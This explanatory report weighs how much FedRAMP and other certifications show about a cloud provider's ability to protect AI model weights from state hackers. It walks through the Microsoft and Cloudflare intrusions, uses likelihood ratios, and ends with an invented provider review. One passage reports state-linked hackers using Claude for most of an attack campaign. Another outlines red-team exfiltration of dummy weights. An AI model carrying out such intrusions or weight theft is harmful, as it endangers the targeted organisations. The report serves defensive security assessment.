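Few AI companies say publicly which attackers their security should stop. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it activated a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect the model's weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It explicitly excluded state programs that target the company with new methods or compromised employees, and the same month Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders too. The measures included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for access to the weights, neither of which the FedRAMP High baseline requires.

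Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommends RAND level SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models, so they don't show what the company's current security can stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that some developers commit to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that securing buildings and hardware suppliers would probably take years.

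OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, though this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The group they helped is planning for 2028 or 2029, which suggests the leading companies don't think they have reached SL5 yet. Companies have a commercial reason to sound secure, so a developer's statement that it can't stop targeted state attacks is more believable than a claim that it can. A buyer should not treat the same developer's FedRAMP certification as a stronger promise.

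### How two state intrusions went around the strong controls

In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service began guessing passwords for an old Microsoft test environment. According to Microsoft, they tried a small number of common passwords on a few accounts and sent the attempts through many home internet connections to avoid triggering an alarm. They got in through an account that did not have multi-factor authentication.

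Through that account, they found an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They took control of it, created more applications, and set up a new user account to approve them. They then used the test application to grant a role that gives access to Exchange Online mailboxes. They used that role to copy email from a small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior executives and security and legal staff. At first they seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

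Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later. In March it reported that the hackers were using passwords and keys from the stolen email to try to gain more access. They had accessed some source code and internal systems, but Microsoft had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it runs for customers. In April CISA ordered the affected federal agencies to examine their stolen correspondence with Microsoft and replace any exposed credentials.

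One of the world's most capable intelligence services thus got in by guessing a password. The High baseline addresses the weaknesses it used by requiring multi-factor login, the removal of unneeded accounts, and least privilege for applications. The case supports using those controls but not relying on a FedRAMP authorization, because the test environment was presumably outside any boundary that an assessor examined.

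Earlier in 2023, hackers linked to China had forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key and read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. A federal review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the theft, and that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

In a third case, which ended better for the defender, Cloudflare found an intruder in its internal systems on 23 November 2023. Cloudflare sells network services and holds a FedRAMP authorization for its government product. It believes a state was responsible for the intrusion. The hackers used one access token and three program logins stolen in an earlier breach of Okta, Cloudflare's login provider. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after that breach but missed these four because it believed they were unused.

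The intruder read internal documentation and some source code, and tried to get into a data center that wasn't yet in operation. Cloudflare says its access controls and hardware login keys kept him from moving further, and that he reached no customer data. This is the company's own account, but it fits the comparison in the table. Strong login controls did not stop him from getting in with credentials for programs, but they appear to have limited the damage.

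These cases show that state attackers use simple methods when those work, and that they look for entry points in test systems, suppliers and old credentials. The cases can't show how often such controls work, because failed and undiscovered attacks rarely become public. None of the companies reported a theft of model weights.

### Hacking skill from AI models

RAND defines its classes largely by how many skilled people an operation can use, and AI models may change who has access to such skill. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that sophisticated attacks have rarely happened on a large scale partly because expert-level capacity is hard to assemble. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

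In November 2025, Anthropic described an early example in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its model Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. A few of the intrusions succeeded, though the model's output also listed credentials that didn't work. The case shows that AI can replace much of the labor in an attack, but it doesn't show that a weaker group could have done the same, because these attackers already had state backing.

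A criminal group with a strong model could plausibly search for unknown flaws, write exploits and study a target's network at a scale that used to require dozens of specialists. It still wouldn't have a state's wiretaps, legal powers or long-placed agents. The SL3 attacker of 2024 may therefore come to match the SL4 attacker more closely in software skill but remain weaker in the human and physical methods listed in the table. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, but this helps only if they repair the flaws before someone else finds them.

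## How to weigh an authorization in a security decision

A provider that can stop a state attacker will probably hold a FedRAMP authorization, but so will many providers that can't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence, such as an authorization, if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to change one's mind about the claim. An authorization can have a high ratio for one claim and a ratio close to 1 for another.

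### One certificate, two claims

Suppose 200 software providers sell to the government and half of them are competently run. Of the competent ones, 60% hold an authorization, compared with 10% of the rest, a ratio of 6. These figures, like those in the examples below, are invented. Of the 70 authorized providers, 60 are competent, so learning that a provider is authorized raises the estimated probability that it is competent from 50% to 86%.

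The claim about state attackers needs a different population, here a hypothetical 2,000 large cloud providers (far more than exist), of which 100, or 5%, could stop a top state attacker. If 95% of those 100 and 80% of the other 1,900 hold an authorization, the providers that could stop the attacker are only 1.19 times as likely to hold one as the rest. Of the 1,615 authorized providers, 95 could stop the attacker, so learning that a provider is authorized raises the probability that it could do so from 5% to 5.9%.

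A missing authorization would be more informative. Only 5 of the 385 providers without one could stop the attacker, which lowers the belief to 1.3%. Nearly every large cloud provider has a reason to apply, so one without an authorization may have something wrong with it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a young AI company that has never sold to the government. If 3% of competent companies of that kind hold an authorization and 1% of the others do, not having one lowers a 50% belief that a company is competent only to 49.5%.

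For other figures, it is easiest to work with odds. A 5% belief is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by the ratio gives 1.19 to 19, or 5.9%. This table varies the second example:

| Able providers that hold one | Unable providers that hold one | Starting belief | Ratio | Belief if the provider holds one | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 1.19 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 5% | 1.25 | 6.2% | 0% |
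| 95% | 40% | 5% | 2.38 | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 9.5 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 80% | 20% | 1.19 | 22.9% | 5.9% |

The ratio depends mostly on what share of unable providers hold an authorization. Even if every able provider held one, the result would hardly change. Raising the chance that a provider is able from 5% to 50% would take a ratio of 19, so no more than one unable provider in 20 could hold an authorization. That seems implausible if RAND is right that ordinary commercial security can't keep out a capable state.

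Nobody has measured these percentages, and readers may prefer others. But an authorization is strong evidence that a provider can resist state attackers only if few vulnerable providers get one.

### Several certificates from the same evidence

A provider's website may list a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate next to its FedRAMP authorization. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on how a service company protects its customers' data, and ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. If 60% of competent providers and 20% of the others hold each of the three, each has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which would raise a 50% belief that the provider is competent to 96%.

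Multiplying the certificates' ratios is only correct if, within each group, holding one certificate doesn't make the others more likely. In practice, the same security team often answers all the auditors with the same policies and scan results, and a company that has learned to pass one audit will find the next one easier. Suppose that 80% of the weaker providers with the first certificate also get the second, and 90% of those get the third, while the shares for competent providers are 90% and 95%. Then 51.3% of competent providers and 14.4% of weaker ones hold all three. The combined ratio is about 3.6, which raises the belief that a provider is competent to 78%, compared with 75% for one certificate alone.

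The audits also overlap in what they examine. Schoenfeld found in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that about 29% of S&P 500 companies receive SOC audits. Amazon Web Services' audit covers 92 controls, including some on encrypted data transfers and software development, two topics that FedRAMP's baselines also address. Different companies' certificates can also share evidence through inheritance. HITRUST (2026), which runs its own security certification, says 69.7% of its assessments used inheritance.

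One fault can undermine several certificates at once. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a whistleblower's allegation that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Delve also allegedly sent its customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. The anonymous writer DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that the fabricated evidence included records of board meetings and tests that never took place. Delve denies generating the reports and, according to Development Corporate, says it provides templates to independent, accredited auditors. If the accusation is true, seeing both certificates from a Delve customer gave a buyer no more reason for confidence than seeing one.

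A second certificate is most useful when it covers something the first one didn't. For someone guarding model weights, an ISO certificate that covers the training cluster could be more useful than a third audit of the government service. HITRUST warns that even a professionally prepared report can be insufficient if its scope doesn't match the service a customer uses. HITRUST offers a competing certification, but the warning applies to that too.

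### Whether controls and certificates go with fewer breaches

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence that security controls reduce incidents. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021 and analyzes the 993 firms that knew about official security guidance from 2017. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, because attractive targets buy more protection and many firms buy it only after an attack.

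To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that should influence incidents only through the controls. Their variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, which suggests that it adopted controls early. They estimated effects for large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services. Adopting all six basic controls, including two-factor login, encryption and prompt updates, cut the chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. Having 18 of the survey's 20 controls instead of 13 cut it from 81% to 58%.

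These effects are large but uncertain. The standard error for the six controls implies a 95% range from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The method also assumes that firms that followed the guidance differed from other firms only in their controls, but a vigilant firm probably takes other precautions that the survey didn't count. Gandal and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger than their estimate, since some firms may have followed the guidance only after an attack. They count attempted attacks that the security team had to handle as incidents, and only about 10% of affected firms reported harm.

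How a control is implemented may matter more than whether it exists. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) compares 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that measured 128 effects. Reducing the openings for attackers and installing security updates quickly were consistently the most effective measures. The insurance broker Marsh found that organizations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure for multi-factor login was 1.44, the lowest of the 11 controls tested. Yet a Microsoft study found that multi-factor login reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. One possible explanation is that organizations leave some accounts without it. A list of exempt accounts is therefore more useful than an assessor's finding of "satisfied". Few of the 18 studies could show cause and effect, so organizations that harden their systems may make fewer claims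 because they are more careful in general.

The evidence on certificates themselves is weaker. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations for a short list of basic protections. NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, says certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. That figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate. The few that volunteered may well have been safer before they applied.

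HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* presents breach rates as proof that its certification works. The company says 99.62% of certified environments had no breach and contrasts this with a Munich Re survey in which more than 40% of organizations reported one. The comparison is unfair because HITRUST counts breaches only in the certified environments, while the survey covered whole organizations.

Two other studies had mixed results. An analysis of ISO 27001 certification at electricity grid operators, listed by the Norwegian university NTNU, predicted better technical security for small operators and worse for large ones, with no clear result for those in between. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) studied Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies products such as smartcards and operating systems at several assurance levels. It matched 5,356 certificates with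 a public database of software flaws. Among products other than smartcards, those with higher levels had less severe flaws, with a rank correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study found no clear link between the level and the number of flaws.

Janovsky and colleagues compared certified products only with one another, so their study can't show whether certification is better than none. They also read 25 updates to certified products that had known flaws. Several of the updates included an argument that the flaw was outside the certified scope, but the explanation was in an unpublished document. A reader of a FedRAMP package should watch for the same argument.

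Comparing companies by their breaches is difficult, because a company that looks harder for intruders will find more of them. S&P Global found that companies that disclosed breaches had higher average security scores than those that reported none. Counting security products doesn't help much either. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues) found little difference in the breadth of security products between firms hit by ransomware and similar firms that weren't.

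No published study appears to compare breach rates for services with and without a FedRAMP authorization. GAO found that agencies use both kinds, so the government could collect the data, but learning much from them would take a long time. Suppose attackers breach 0.38% of the roughly 660 authorized services each year, the rate implied by HITRUST's figure. That would be two or three breaches a year. If they breached an equally large group of similar unauthorized services twice as often, researchers would need about nine years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thefts of model weights by states are probably rarer, and the victims might never notice them.

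### Reviewing a package in five steps

Without breach rates, a buyer has to judge the individual package. The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. **State the claim and the attacker.** "The service is secure" is too vague to test. "A criminal gang could not read our contracts" needs different evidence from "a leading state's routine operation could not copy the weights within two years".
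2. **Match the boundary to the weights.** List every copy, including backups and copies held by partners, and mark which ones are inside the authorization boundary. The earlier example with four copies shows how little it can help to protect only one. If the most valuable copies are outside, go straight to the last step for those copies.
3. **Read the assessment together with the open flaws.** For each control that protects the weights, find out what the assessor tested, on which machines, and whether an open flaw or an approved deviation defeats it.
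4. **Check a year of monitoring records.** Look for the warning signs described earlier, such as closed flaws that come back, and ask who reads the provider's reports.
5. **Ask for what is missing.** Put the questions in writing and record any refusals. A provider may have a good reason to withhold a network diagram, but it could still let the reviewer read it under supervision.

The boundary check may take an afternoon. A full Rev5 security plan often has 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (2025), so few buyers should start by reading it from the beginning.

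| Document | What to look for | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace listing and list of included services | Route, class, dates and products covered | Anyone |
| Security plan with boundary and data-flow diagrams | Storage that holds the weights, outside connections, maintenance staff | Agencies; others with the provider's consent |
| Control implementation summary and customer responsibility matrix | Who manages the keys to the weights | Agencies; others with the provider's consent |
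| Assessment report and test workbook, or the Security Decision Record under 20x | What the assessor tested, who chose the samples, which risks the assessor lowered | Agencies; others with the provider's consent |
| Penetration test and red-team reports | Starting point, objective, length, attack paths left out | Agencies; others with the provider's consent |
| Plan of action and milestones, or list of accepted vulnerabilities | Age of each serious flaw and the reason it is still open | Agencies; others may have to settle for a summary |
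| Monitoring reports | Overdue repairs, failed scans, incidents | Agencies; others may have to settle for a summary |
| FedRAMP's own report on the package | Conditions and doubts | Agencies |
| List of weight copies and of everyone who can reach them | Copies outside the boundary, foreign or contracted staff | Only those the provider chooses to show; not a standard part of the package |

A private customer generally depends on the provider's goodwill or its own bargaining power to get the provider's security reports. The best time to ask for them is before signing the contract, which can also guarantee access to later reports.

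### Further evidence that would move the judgment

A red-team exercise modeled on a state attacker could change the judgment of a provider's security more than anything in the standard package. The team would try to copy a dummy file the size of the real model weights, without warning the provider's security staff. The team should be free to start from any system that connects to the weights, including those outside the authorization boundary. One part could begin with an employee who volunteers to act as if a foreign intelligence service had recruited them.

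Even a demanding exercise involves much less work than a state attack. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while RAND's rough figure for one routine state operation is 100 people for a year, or 40 times as much. The provider can partly offset this by giving the testers an engineer's laptop, network maps and source code at the start. If the testers still fail, that is moderate evidence of good security. If they succeed, the provider almost certainly can't stop a state, because a state could do the same with far more labor.

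Other evidence costs less:

- The number of people who can copy the weights, with login records to confirm it.
- A measurement of how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights when someone tries to get around the limit.
- Records of sensitive operations that needed a second person's approval, including requests that the second person refused.
- An outside laboratory's report on whether someone with physical access to the chips could read the weights.

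A policy document on any of these subjects would be much weaker evidence, because a vulnerable provider can write one just as easily.

### For and against relying on the authorization

A buyer who ignored FedRAMP would usually have to rely on a questionnaire and a sales call. An authorization is better because it means the provider has gone through a review against a common minimum of protections, and the Israeli study suggests that such protections help against ordinary attackers.

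Outside specialists have also spent time examining the service. One provider paid its assessor $367,000, which would buy about 1,200 hours at the $300 an hour that Schoenfeld assumes for SOC audits. That is more time than most customers could spend checking a supplier.

Managers who lie in the documents also risk prosecution. The former Accenture manager faces fraud charges over statements of this kind, while an exaggerated answer to a private questionnaire would rarely lead to a criminal case.

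However, the provider chooses and pays the assessor, and auditors have found agencies that could not show they had read the assessment results. The law can punish a provider for a lie that somebody discovers, but not for honestly describing a narrow boundary or misunderstanding its own system. FedRAMP may also authorize a service while serious doubts remain, as it did with GCC High. An authorization also does harm if a buyer stops asking questions because of it.

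The arguments for relying on an authorization are stronger when a buyer wants to store ordinary business files and worries about criminals, though the buyer should still check the boundary and the open flaws. The arguments against are much stronger when the buyer wants to protect model weights from state attackers. The common minimum leaves out most of the protections RAND recommends for defending against states, and the assessor may have spent the 1,200 hours on systems that hold no weights. The threat of prosecution helps only if the documents make a claim about the weights that could be false.

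### A review of one invented provider

Suppose an AI developer wants to rent servers from Harrow Cloud, an invented company, to run its newest model. Harrow has a Class D certification under Rev5, and its sales staff say this proves the model's weights will be safe from foreign governments.

The developer's reviewer writes down the claim that a routine operation by a leading state would fail to copy the weights from Harrow within two years. She gives this claim a 5% probability before considering the certification and 5.9% after.

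She then asks where the weights would be stored. The certification covers Harrow's government region, but Harrow had planned to use its commercial region, which has more AI chips. After negotiation, Harrow offers space in the government region. The reviewer notices that the nightly backups would still go to commercial storage, and Harrow agrees to keep them inside the boundary.

She finds in the assessment report that the assessor tested the encryption of customers' disks and spent three weeks trying, without success, to get from a customer account into the management system. Harrow's own red team had attacked a billing database. The plan of action and milestones lists one flaw that matters a lot for the weights, a maintenance login that lets 60 engineers read the memory of running servers. The assessor rated this Moderate, and an agency official accepted it three years ago as an operational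 requirement. That may have been reasonable for the agency's public documents.

According to the monitoring record, Harrow repaired serious flaws in nine days on average and missed no deadlines. This makes the reviewer more confident that the company is competently run, but it hardly changes her estimate of the risk from the state attacker, who could recruit one of the 60 engineers.

Because the contract is large, Harrow agrees to a 12-week exercise in which an outside red team starts from an engineer's laptop. In the seventh week, the team uses the maintenance login to copy the dummy file. Harrow's staff notice two days later.

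The reviewer estimates that such a team would succeed against 10% of certified providers that can stop a routine state operation and 70% of those that can't. The team's success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, which lowers her probability that Harrow can stop such an operation from 5.9% to 0.9%. If the team had failed, the ratio would have been 90/30, or 3, and her probability would have risen to about 16%. Neither result would justify putting the newest weights at Harrow if the developer needs them to be safe from states.

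The developer decides to store its contracts there, along with an older model whose weights it has already published. Harrow removes the maintenance login and asks for another exercise. The reviewer insists on adding a second team, because the first would probably start by checking the route it already knows.
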